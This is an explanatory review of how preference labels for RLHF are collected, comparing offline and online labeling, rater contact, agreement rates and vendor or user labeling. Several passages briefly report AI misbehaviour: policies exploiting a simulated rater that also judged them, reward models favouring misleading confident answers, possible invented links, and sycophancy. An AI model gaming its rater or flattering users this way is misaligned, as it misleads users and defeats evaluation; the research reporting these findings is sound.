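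Song and colleagues proved that some methods need much better coverage than others. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With a fixed dataset, it is guaranteed to find the best policy only if $C$ is bounded for every possible policy. RLHF with a reward model needs $C$ to be bounded only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting model, because its KL penalty keeps the policy in that region. $C$ can still be very large within that region.

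An offline learner inherits its coverage from the dataset, whereas an online learner can create its own, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, estimated what this is worth. If $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains after training and $C$ is a related measure of coverage, the number of labels needed grows as follows:

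$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many offline labels but only twice as many on-policy ones. Each batch improves the policy, so the next batch contains more of the outputs that matter.

These formulas leave out constants, so they can't predict how many labels a real project needs. The offline formula describes a worst case, and the proof assumes that raters' choices always follow one fixed reward function. Kim and colleagues' theory favours fresh outputs but not continuous collection. In their on-policy result, the policy changes only between batches, and each batch has to be large enough for the next policy to have better coverage. They also designed a mixture of outputs that needs only two rounds of labeling.

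### How DeepMind saved labels

Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open language model. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and maths. Their simulated rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It scored two responses, turned the difference in scores into a probability and chose between them at random using that probability, so the response with the lower score sometimes won.

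The offline baseline took every pair from the starting model. The team saved its policy every 160 steps and kept the version that did best on a separate set of prompts, which gave the baseline some protection against over-optimization.

The online algorithm's small updates after every 64 comparisons avoid the cost of retraining from scratch, but earlier methods of this kind tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The team prevented this with what it calls an affirmative nudge. When the policy learns from a response $Y$ paired with $Y'$, the strength of the push towards $Y$ is

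$$p(Y \succeq Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that a rater would choose $Y$, and $\epsilon$ is the nudge, a small positive number. If $p$ is 0.8, then without the nudge the better response gets a push of +0.30 and the worse one −0.30. With a nudge of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, they get +0.35 and −0.25. Tang and colleagues had found that training on pairs often made even the winning responses less likely, and the nudge may work by counteracting this.

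The last part of the method is the choice of pairs. The team added 100 small networks to the reward model, each with its own estimate of the reward. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair on which the 100 predictions of the rater's choice vary most. If every network gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, the variance is zero and the algorithm will avoid the pair. If half of them give the first response a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a rater's choice will show which half is closer to the truth. One prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

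With all these parts, fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same win rate against the starting model as 200,000 offline choices. Without the 100 networks, the online algorithm still did much better than the offline one, but worse than the full version.

It is hard to credit the whole saving to the collection schedule, partly because the online policy trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, whereas the offline policy trained on random pairs. An offline run could also use the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, since choosing them needs no extra labels. The team tuned each algorithm by trial and error but reports no offline run with the same policy updates.

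Second, the result provides little evidence about batched collection. The team's batched algorithm first replaced its policy after 25,600 comparisons, so at 20,000 it was still the same as the offline algorithm, while the online algorithm had updated about 312 times. The tenfold saving therefore comes from comparing updates every 64 labels with no updates at all.

### The projection to a billion labels

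Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million online labels would match 1 billion offline labels. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ is the number of labels at which the model wins half the time, and $b$ sets how quickly its remaining losses shrink. Setting the two methods' win rates equal shows that the matching number of offline labels grows as the number of online labels raised to the power $b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}$. Going from 20,000 to 1 million online labels is a 50-fold increase, while the matching offline number rises 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to 1 billion. The ratio of the two exponents must then be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold.

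The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison each, so the offline curve extends about 5,000 times beyond the data. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If poor coverage stopped offline training at a lower level, no number of offline labels would be enough, and the saving would be larger than projected. If the online method levelled off first, the saving would be smaller.

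### Small delays do little harm

In an important earlier study, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training but did not measure savings in labels. Both methods learned from the same fixed dataset, labelled by a model with 11 billion parameters. Online training still reached higher peak performance on all four tasks, so fresh sampling can provide some of its benefit without new labels.

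To test whether better coverage explained the advantage of online training, the team saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. On most tasks this barely helped. The order of the pairs seemed to matter, because a policy learns most from outputs like those it currently produces. However, when the policy was trained only to imitate the better response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Under the main training method, a small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the outputs could be slightly out of date.

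Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of such delays in 2025, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A program checked the answers to maths problems, and an existing reward model scored open-ended responses. The table gives accuracy on a maths test and win rates on a chat benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Training steps between updates of the model that writes the outputs | Maths accuracy | Chat win rate |
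|---|---|---|
| no training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| never updated (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 1 (fully online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Updating every 10 steps kept nearly all of the benefit on both tasks, and updating every 100 steps did the same on maths. Human labels that arrive a little late should therefore still be useful, although a "step" in this experiment does not correspond to a fixed number of human comparisons.

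### When fresh outputs or careful selection did not help

A model's own outputs are not always the best ones to compare. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models either on their own responses or on a public dataset of responses from other models. An automatic preference model labelled both sets. After one round, the win rates on a chat benchmark were:

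| Model | Before training | Trained on others' responses | Trained on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr's result changed in the second round. After training on others' responses, it reached a win rate of 33.3% with a second round on its own responses, compared with 23.8% with a second round on others'. Coverage may explain this, since a weak model rarely writes a good response and comparisons of its outputs therefore show little about what good responses look like. *InCo-DPO* (2025) similarly reports that a base model learned more from a much stronger model's pairs than from its own, while models that had already learned to follow instructions did better with their own.

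The type of task may matter too. According to *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), a model's own outputs worked best for maths and coding, other models' outputs worked best for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and a mixture beat either alone. OpenAI's 2020 project had also ended up with a mixture, though this wasn't planned.

Choosing pairs carefully has had mixed results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random selection from the current policy's outputs, using the same number of labels. Active selection brought little or no gain in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long, though it sometimes prevented a small model from losing general abilities during training. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and only one selection method, which picked pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. DeepMind's method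 instead picks pairs on which its estimates disagree, so the two results are compatible.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, a method that encourages the policy to produce kinds of responses that were rare in past comparisons. After three rounds with a reward model as the rater, DEPO had a win rate of 74.1% on prompts like those in training, compared with 72.5% for ordinary online DPO. Online DPO had risen from 62.4% after the first round, so the extra rounds contributed much more than the exploration method. DEPO's advantage was larger on programming problems, where test cases decided which program was better. It solved 62.5% of the easy problems, compared with 57.6% for online DPO. Special exploration may also be unnecessary in theory, since *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*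 (2025) proves that following the current best estimate can be efficient.

### What simulated raters leave out

The argument about coverage also applies to human raters, since it depends on which outputs they see. Anthropic's controlled run with human raters also favoured newer outputs, though it did not measure how many labels they saved. It is much less certain that the saving with human raters would be as large as DeepMind's.

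A simulated rater answers immediately and applies the same standard throughout. It needs no instructions, so it can't misunderstand them, and it takes no shortcuts. Differences in skill between real raters are easier to allow for than changes in a rater's standards over time. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, developed algorithms that account for differences in raters' competence.

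Informative pairs may also be the ones on which people most need guidance. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether a remark about the water in vegetables is positive or neutral until a researcher gave them a rule, whereas DeepMind's simulator has a stable tendency toward one answer. An algorithm that seeks out such pairs would keep sending people more of them.

In DeepMind's experiment, the same simulator supplied the training choices and judged the final models, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's quirks would have scored well. Oh and colleagues found this problem when they used a weak reward model as both rater and judge. Some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by over 10 points. DeepMind's simulator was far stronger, but no one checked whether people also preferred the resulting model.

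### What would a tenfold saving be worth?

This is a rough estimate of what continuous labeling by people might cost. Asghari and colleagues had no human raters, so every cost and time here is an assumption. If a comparison takes three minutes and raters earn $20 an hour, each label costs $1. The offline plan needs 200,000 labels, and the online plan needs 20,000, in 313 groups of 64.

If 64 raters each label one pair per group, the software has to wait for the slowest rater. If that rater takes six minutes, and updating the models and writing new responses takes another two, the run lasts about 42 hours, and all 64 raters have to be on duty throughout.

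| Plan | Labels | Paid hours | Cost of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| offline | 200,000 | 10,000 | $200,000 |
| online, raters wait for each update | 20,000 | 2,670 | $53,400 |
| online, raters work from a queue | 20,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 |

Waiting uses up much of the saving on wages, but the online plan is still much cheaper. Idle computers could cost more, since 1,000 chips at $3 an hour would add about $94,000 if they sat unused for six minutes in every cycle. A queue avoids most of this waiting, as OpenAI's did in 2019, and the results on small delays suggest that using slightly older outputs would do little harm.

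A queue does not give researchers time to check the labels, which was the main problem in 2019. The online plan would need 2.8 to 7.7 times as many labels if its raters were as unreliable as those of 2019 and made only random mistakes, based on the two published agreement rates for that year. That is about 56,000 to 154,000 labels, which would reduce the tenfold saving to between 3.6-fold and 1.3-fold. If raters tended to make the same mistakes, the damage could be greater.

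Small batches might keep much of the saving while leaving time for checks. Thirteen raters could label 2,000 pairs in a working day, and researchers could review a sample before updating the models. Ten such batches would make up the 20,000 labels. The DeepMind experiment tested updates only every 64 labels and every 25,600, so it is unknown how much of the saving would remain with batches of 2,000. Researchers could test this with the same simulator, without hiring raters.

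## Does direct contact with researchers improve raters' labels?

Direct contact probably helps most when it exposes a shared misunderstanding or a fault in the instructions. There is little evidence that it makes raters better at comparing model outputs. The closest controlled tests come from projects in which crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote test questions instead of comparing outputs. In one of these projects, giving workers access to a chatroom with experts had no measurable effect on the data.

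### What contact could do

Contact could improve labels in at least four ways, each with different expected results:

| What contact does | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| settles ambiguous cases | a researcher decides whether a summary may leave out the question at the end of a post | raters agree more on similar cases later, but no more on clear ones |
| shows raters where they differ from researchers | a researcher points out that a rater nearly always picks the longer summary | raters agree more with researchers, even where they already agreed with each other |
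| reveals faults in the instructions | several raters ask whether a joke counts as inaccurate | labels improve for everyone who reads the corrected instructions |
| lets raters report bugs | a rater notices that the website shows the same summary twice | the team loses fewer labels after a fault, but gains nothing while the software works |

How much contact a team needs depends on how contact improves the labels. If the main benefit is better instructions, researchers can talk to a few raters and rewrite the instructions for all the others, but correcting personal habits takes contact with every rater.

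Raters can also give each other some of the feedback. In OpenAI's project on summarizing whole books, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave detailed comments on a task, and the first rater had a chance to respond. This is useful because the second rater may be the one who misread the text. Raters and researchers also exchanged feedback on Slack.

### Tests with people who write examples

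The closest test of a chatroom is *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote one statement that was definitely correct given the sentence, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. For instance, given "Jenny loves all animals", "Jenny loves cats" is correct and "Jenny hates dogs" is incorrect. Researchers use such examples to train and test language models on inference.

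The team split the workers into three groups of similar ability. The first group, of 37, worked without expert guidance. For the second, of 30, linguists studied each week's examples for shortcuts and wrote new rules for the next week. They banned words that gave away the answer and paid small bonuses for harder constructions, such as a statement that shares no content words with the original sentence. The third group, of 32, worked the same way as the second but could also talk to the linguists in a Slack chatroom. Each group wrote about 3,500 examples a week for five weeks.

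The linguists' rules made the examples harder. By the end, a RoBERTa language model trained on an older inference dataset classified 87% of the unguided group's examples correctly, compared with 82% for the group with linguists and 84% for the group that also had the chatroom. But models trained on the three new datasets did about equally well on two tests from outside the project. Involving the linguists raised the cost per example by 31%, or by 58% with the chatroom, which took another eight to ten hours of the linguists' time each week.

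This is weaker evidence against contact than it first appears, because the group without a chatroom also had contact with the linguists. The linguists wrote to workers who often failed to follow the bonus rules and explained their mistakes, by email in one group and mostly through Slack in the other, so the experiment mainly compared two channels of contact. The chatroom may also have helped with ambiguous cases. Most questions there were about whether a particular strategy satisfied a rule, and in the last two weeks the chatroom group's attempts at the bonus rules passed the checks more often. But that group attempted the rules less often overall, on 21% of examples compared with 29%, so its members may have been more selective about when to try.

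*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) tested a more demanding kind of contact. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, were randomly assigned to four groups that wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages. One group only wrote questions, and another also explained what made each question difficult. The other two had a tutorial and three practice rounds. After each round, graders scored the workers' questions, sent feedback and dropped the lowest-scoring workers. Experts did all the grading for one of these two groups, and the best crowdworkers did most of it for the other.

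The team collected about 1,500 questions per group and measured how far people outscored two language models. On questions where everyone who checked the answer agreed, the leads in percentage points were:

| Group | Lead over RoBERTa | Lead over UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| questions only | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| questions and explanations | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| training, feedback mostly from crowdworkers | 9.7 | 1.4 |
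| training, feedback from experts | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Expert feedback produced the hardest questions by both measures. The experts also graded more consistently than the crowdworkers, with agreement of 0.65 compared with 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the group that crowdworkers mostly graded, question difficulty rose most after the one round that experts graded.

Still, the experiment can't separate the effect of teaching from that of selection. Only 20% of the workers who finished the tutorial qualified for the final round, so the gains may have come more from selecting good writers than from training them. OpenAI's 2020 project has the same problem, since it trained its raters and also dismissed the weakest. In the experiment, training also raised the cost of a question from $1.75 to $3.76, because the team paid for practice questions that it left out of the final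 dataset. The experts' time, about 30 minutes per worker in each round, brought the cost to $4.23. Most of the increase was a one-off expense, because workers who had finished training wrote further questions at the original price.

Preference labels are collected for training, but neither experiment showed a clear benefit from training on the better data. Nangia and colleagues thought their datasets might be too small to show one. There is also good reason to expect different results when people compare outputs rather than write examples. A writer decides what goes into the dataset and can make it harder or more varied, whereas a rater chooses between existing outputs, so contact can improve only that choice.

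Inference examples also usually have an answer that other people can confirm. In Parrish and colleagues' unguided group, 94% of the examples passed this check. A pair like the two wedding-dress summaries has no agreed answer until somebody decides how much weight to give accuracy and coverage. Researchers and raters therefore have more to settle in preference work, and contact may help more there than the chatroom result suggests.

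### A year of direct and indirect contact

The more recent *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year, from May 2024. Seven annotators worked for IBM and talked to the researchers directly by chat, email and video call. Another 40 worked through an outside company, and all messages to and from them passed through an intermediary. Both groups held conversations with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. They were supposed to ask difficult questions, find relevant passages and correct the chatbot's answers.

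Both groups did a small pilot, and the researchers then told both that their conversations were too easy. The averages per conversation show what happened next:

| | Outside group, pilot | IBM group, pilot | Outside group, after feedback | IBM group, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| corrected answers | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

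The IBM group and the outside group started close together, and the gap widened only after the feedback. If the IBM annotators had been better from the start, the pilot should have shown a larger gap. Much of the later gap is due to longer conversations, but some remains after accounting for length. The IBM group corrected about 92% of the chatbot's answers, compared with about 71% for the outside group.

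Pay is the main alternative explanation. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour, while the outside group earned a fee for each accepted conversation. A request for longer and harder conversations doesn't change an hourly worker's pay rate, but it lowers the hourly earnings of someone paid per conversation. The IBM annotators were also more experienced.

Reviewers accepted 87% of the IBM group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's. This difference is hard to interpret because the IBM annotators were also the reviewers. They also accepted 72% of a set of conversations written by a language model, although these drew on a narrower range of passages.

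The study's most useful evidence concerns faulty instructions. The seven IBM annotators had direct contact with the researchers and told them which parts of the task were confusing. The same problems showed up in the outside group's conversations, but the researchers received no comments from that group on the training materials. The researchers used the IBM annotators' comments to rewrite the guidelines and videos for all 47 annotators.

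### Two ways to manage raters

Two well-known projects in 2022 trained chat assistants with very different amounts of rater supervision. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good a use of its money as a smaller, carefully checked one.

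Anthropic selected raters by reading their side of the conversations and did not check their choices. It guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions with the model would also judge its responses well. About 20 of the most prolific raters supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic invited the selected raters to a Slack channel, mainly so they could raise problems and make sure their pay was fair. For example, when raters pointed out that best-of-N models took longer to respond, Anthropic raised their pay.

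The team later compared the crowdworkers' choices with its own on about 320 comparisons. They agreed only about 63% of the time, which the team called poor. Training still worked, in that crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though these judges may have shared the tastes of the people who supplied the labels. Agreement with Anthropic's researchers doesn't depend on those judges, and the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from crowdworkers' choices. This can happen when many of the raters' mistakes are random.

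OpenAI supervised the raters for its InstructGPT models closely, as it had in its 2020 project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a screening test in which candidates ranked outputs, flagged sensitive text and wrote responses to delicate requests. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, though it didn't apply the cutoff strictly. It kept the team to about 40 people to make communication easier. The researchers gave the raters detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

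These raters agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test or supplied training data. They agreed with each other more often, 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, so this comparison doesn't suggest that screening and supervision made raters more consistent with one another. The screened raters may have agreed less because OpenAI selected them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, which may have brought in a wider range of views. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 63%, which measures agreement between raters and researchers.

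OpenAI used the second group mainly to test whether the models had merely learned the habits of the people who trained them. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about as strongly as the training raters did. In a related test, OpenAI split its training raters into five groups and trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%, so most of what they had learned was common to all the raters.

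Both projects produced assistants that raters liked, so a team can succeed without close supervision. But we can't tell from them which approach gives better labels, because they used different models, requests and training methods. Both had plenty of data. Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons, and OpenAI collected at least 198,000 by having raters rank four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 requests.

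### What is higher agreement worth?

If raters' mistakes are random, it is possible to calculate how many labels better agreement saves. Suppose researchers have a slight preference for summaries that mention a person's age, and choose them with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ when everything else is equal. A rater makes the same choice as a researcher with probability $p$ and the opposite choice otherwise. The rater then chooses the summary with the age with probability

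$$p\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)+(1-p)\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)=\tfrac12+(2p-1)\,\delta$$

Random mistakes shrink the preference by a factor of $2p-1$ but do not reverse it. The noise in a set of $n$ labels falls only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the number needed to detect the preference grows as

$$n \propto \frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

If researchers choose the summary with the age 55% of the time, these are the labels needed before the preference stands two standard errors away from an even split:

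| Agreement with researchers | How often raters choose the summary with the age | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.0% | 400 |
| 77% | 52.7% | about 1,400 |
| 65% | 51.5% | about 4,400 |
| 63% | 51.3% | about 5,900 |

Raising agreement from 65% to 77% therefore has about the same effect as collecting 3.2 times as many labels. But extra labels bring diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of 1.1 points in reward model accuracy per doubling of the data. At that rate, 3.2 times as many labels would add just under 2 points.

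Even so, a very small effect could justify the cost of contact. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, adding the chatroom raised the cost of an example by about 21% compared with using linguists alone. If contact raised the cost of a preference label by the same proportion, an increase in agreement from 65% to 66.5% would offset the extra cost. To detect a difference that small, a team would need about 8,000 comparisons from each group of raters, and researchers would have to label the same 8,000, so an experiment of normal size could easily miss a worthwhile benefit. *Users as Annotators* (2025) also notes that the effect of label quality on a model's final performance can be hard to measure.

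The formula fails when raters share a mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for instance, often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Suppose researchers would choose a response with a dead link 40% of the time. Raters with 77% agreement and only random mistakes would choose it about 45% of the time, so the reward model would still learn that dead links are bad. If a shared liking for links adds 10 points, the figure becomes 55% and the lesson is reversed. In symbols, the raters' preference is now

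$$(2p-1)\,\delta + b$$

where $b$ is the shared bias. More labels reduce the noise but leave $b$ unchanged. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 points and the reward model might learn either lesson. With 10,000 it is half a point, and the model will almost certainly learn the wrong one.

Average agreement would barely reveal the problem. If dead links appear in 2% of comparisons, a 10-point change in agreement on those comparisons changes overall agreement by at most 0.2 points. Yet a policy trained against the reward model could start adding invented links to most of its answers. A message asking raters to open the links might prevent this, so one useful conversation can help more than the change in overall agreement suggests.

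Anthropic's reward model also made mistakes that might have come from a shared bias. On a set of test comparisons, it was confidently wrong three times, each time scoring a thorough-sounding but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The cause is uncertain because researchers wrote these answers by hand, and the answers may have been unlike anything in the training data.

Contact with raters won't remove every shared bias, because some come from the form of the question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports research by Bansal and colleagues in which the preferences people expressed by rating outputs differed significantly from those they expressed by ranking them.

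### Do raters learn to echo researchers?

Higher agreement between raters and researchers means better labels only if the researchers' judgment is the right standard. Agreement would rise whether a rater who talks to researchers every week learns to notice what they notice or learns which answers please an employer.

OpenAI accepted that standard for its 2020 summaries but warned against it for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. Its 2022 project was such a task, and OpenAI said in the paper that "we are aligning to our preferences", because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases.

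Judgments from raters who supplied no training data only partly answer this objection. They show that InstructGPT did not depend on the tastes of 40 particular people. But these raters came from the same suppliers and worked for the same researchers, so they may have applied the same priorities.

Contact can also hide disagreement that developers ought to know about. If everyone discusses the hard cases until they agree, the labels no longer show the initial disagreement. OpenAI's paper notes that having several people label each comparison could show where raters disagree, and that the average preference is not always the right target. For example, when an output mainly affects a minority group, developers might want to give more weight to raters from that group.

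Raters who work without guidance from researchers can still be unrepresentative of users. Most of Anthropic's data came from about 20 people, and Anthropic recruited its Mechanical Turk workers only in the United States. The raters' choices also included the preference for broken links, which few users would share.

A sensible compromise is to guide raters on matters of fact and leave contested values to them. Researchers can explain what a piece of code does, or ask raters to open links, without telling them how to weigh honesty against tact. To check whether raters are echoing the researchers, a team could keep some raters out of contact and give both groups the same questions. If the raters in contact agreed with the researchers more than the other group did, but only on factual questions, they would probably have learned something. A similar shift on political or moral questions would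 suggest that the researchers were passing on their own opinions.

### When the instructions change

Contact often leads researchers to revise the instructions. A new rule for comparing outputs can make old labels wrong, so that they contradict the new ones. The problem is smaller when people write examples instead of comparing outputs. When Parrish and colleagues banned a word, the earlier examples that used it were still correct, and the new ones made the dataset more varied.

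OpenAI changed its instructions during the InstructGPT project as it corrected confusing passages and worked out what it wanted to measure. It also asked raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI therefore trained the reward model on choices that raters might have reversed under the evaluation instructions.

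Suppose a team has 3,000 comparisons between a more helpful answer and a more truthful one, and raters chose the helpful answer 80% of the time. The team changes its priorities and collects 1,000 more, in which raters choose the helpful answer 20% of the time. In the combined data, raters still chose the helpful answer 65% of the time, so the reward model will still score it higher. The team would need 3,000 new labels in total to reach an even split.

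Researchers can limit the damage by recording which version of the instructions applied to each label. After a revision, raters can relabel a sample of old comparisons under the new rules. If few choices change, the old data are safe to keep. If many change for one kind of request, the team can use the time between batches to relabel or drop those comparisons before it trains the next reward model.

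## What happens to the feedback loop when vendors, users or AI models supply the labels?

OpenAI trained and supervised its own raters in 2020, but many teams instead buy labels from a vendor, collect reactions from users of a live product, or have an AI model judge the outputs. Vendors usually deliver labels in batches, and researchers often have to go through them to reach the raters. Users react to the newest model within minutes, but nobody instructs them. AI models can label continuously at little cost, but researchers have to write down everything they want.

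### Six weeks of deliveries

According to Lambert, a contract for about $500,000 of preference data might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including priorities and unusual cases. They spend the early weeks on calibration, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of those batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the data improving its model.

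This leaves few chances to correct a misunderstanding. Suppose the first batch arrives at the end of week 1, and the team needs a week to train on it and find out what is wrong. Raters start following the revised instructions in week 3, the team sees the effect at the end of that week, and a second correction reaches raters in week 5. By contrast, OpenAI's raters in 2020 could ask the researchers questions in a chat room while still working on a batch.

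The team also needs working training and evaluation software before the first delivery. Without it, researchers can't tell the vendor what to change, and Lambert warns that the labels often go stale because they cover outputs from an older model than the team's current one. Postponing the work is hard because vendors schedule their raters weeks or months ahead. A team buying preference data for the first time may reach the last weeks of collection with no clear gain and still have to send raters outputs from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used.

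This schedule resembles the batches that OpenAI chose in 2020 and the weekly ones that Meta used for Llama 2. But a buyer with a fixed delivery calendar gets the next batch on the agreed date, even if its researchers haven't finished checking the last one. Much of the benefit of batches was supposed to come from having time for those checks.

### What gets through an intermediary

IBM's year-long study shows how slow communication between researchers and annotators can be when an outside company supplies the annotators. Rosenthal and colleagues met the company's representative once a week. Annotators could send questions through the representative, and the researchers returned their answers in a batch. The representative then decided how to pass the answers on.

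A survey of the annotators suggests that practice did not make up for this. All seven of IBM's annotators described the steps of the task in the intended order. Some of the 24 outside annotators who answered did not, including three of the ten who had each created more than 100 conversations. The vendor's quality team rejected 309 of 800 conversations before delivery, but IBM's annotators still rejected 31% of the delivered ones they reviewed. Scale's checks had also let bad labels through in 2019.

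IBM tried to build some of the missing feedback into its software, which showed hints when a conversation lacked variety or labels. Annotators rated how much the quality of their work would fall without these hints, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). IBM's own annotators gave an average of 4.3, while the outside group, which had less contact with researchers, gave 2.9.

In December 2024, GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, passed on a new rule from Google to the contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. Raters had been able to skip prompts far outside their expertise, such as a specialist question about cardiology. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that the new rule ended this option. Google defended the change by saying it wants feedback on a wide range of factors, according to Android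 Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024).

Google has a point, because someone who knows nothing about cardiology can still judge whether an answer is clear or follows the user's request. But raters who can't check the facts may tend to pick whichever answer sounds more authoritative. Raters would share this bias, so collecting more labels would not remove it. Skipped prompts also gave developers a list of questions that their raters could not judge. They lose that list unless raters can mark a rating as a guess.

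Raters also had trouble talking to each other. The Alphabet Workers Union filed a federal labor complaint against GlobalLogic in February 2025. The union said the company managed about 1,800 people who worked on Google's AI products (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). It accused GlobalLogic of banning talk about wages on its internal forums and of firing Ricardo Levario, who led a team of raters, for raising the subject. Faith Frontera, a rater, told reporters that the forums had "helped us to feel less robotic and more human" (HR Grapevine, 2025). Google replied that the raters' employer was responsible for their working conditions, and GlobalLogic declined to comment.

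The pay dispute shows how a vendor contract divides responsibility. Google decided which prompts raters had to answer, and GlobalLogic decided where they could talk. In its 2020 project, OpenAI controlled both the instructions and the chat room. Because the dispute was about pay, it is not evidence that the ratings got worse.

Some raters don't know which developer they are working for, so they can't ask it what a rule means. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, and its competitors. Outlier gave clients and projects code names such as "Cabbage Patch" and "Jellyfish Rubrics", and one worker said it strictly forbade discussion of who the clients might be.

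Pay terms can discourage raters from learning the rules. One British worker spent 36 hours over three months on paid tasks and 12 hours on unpaid training, which reduced the starting rate of $15 an hour to about $11. The same worker once prepared for two hours for a project that never started. Others said Outlier paid nothing for a task left unfinished when its timer ran out. A rater on such terms loses money by carefully rereading revised instructions, unlike OpenAI's raters in 2020, who were paid by the hour. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. People who agree to an interview may also have had worse experiences than most.

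Close contact with a vendor's staff is possible, but it can end suddenly. In a first-person account excerpted by Longreads, a worker describes losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. The Slack channel and shared documents would vanish without explanation while the worker was writing rubrics or waiting in a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Mercor, one of the companies in this business, responded that it gives workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". When a rater leaves after two weeks, the project loses what they learned from conversations with researchers. OpenAI kept its good raters for the whole of its 2020 project, so anything they learned this way could improve months of later labels.

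### Users as raters

A user who clicks thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply also supplies a label. The label is for output from the current model, and the user knows why they asked the question. But nobody has told the user what counts as a good answer, and the developer can't ask what the click meant. The user might have liked the facts, the tone or the speed.

A thumbs-up also rates a single reply rather than comparing two. Some products do show two replies and ask which is better, but these choices can be noisy. As an example, Lambert reproduces a pair of ChatGPT replies with nearly the same content.

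Users also judge the answers to their own questions. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also compare the responses. A separate judge might be less likely to reward sycophancy, or flattering people and agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. Developers who rely on users' reactions can't separate the two roles the way they could with hired raters.

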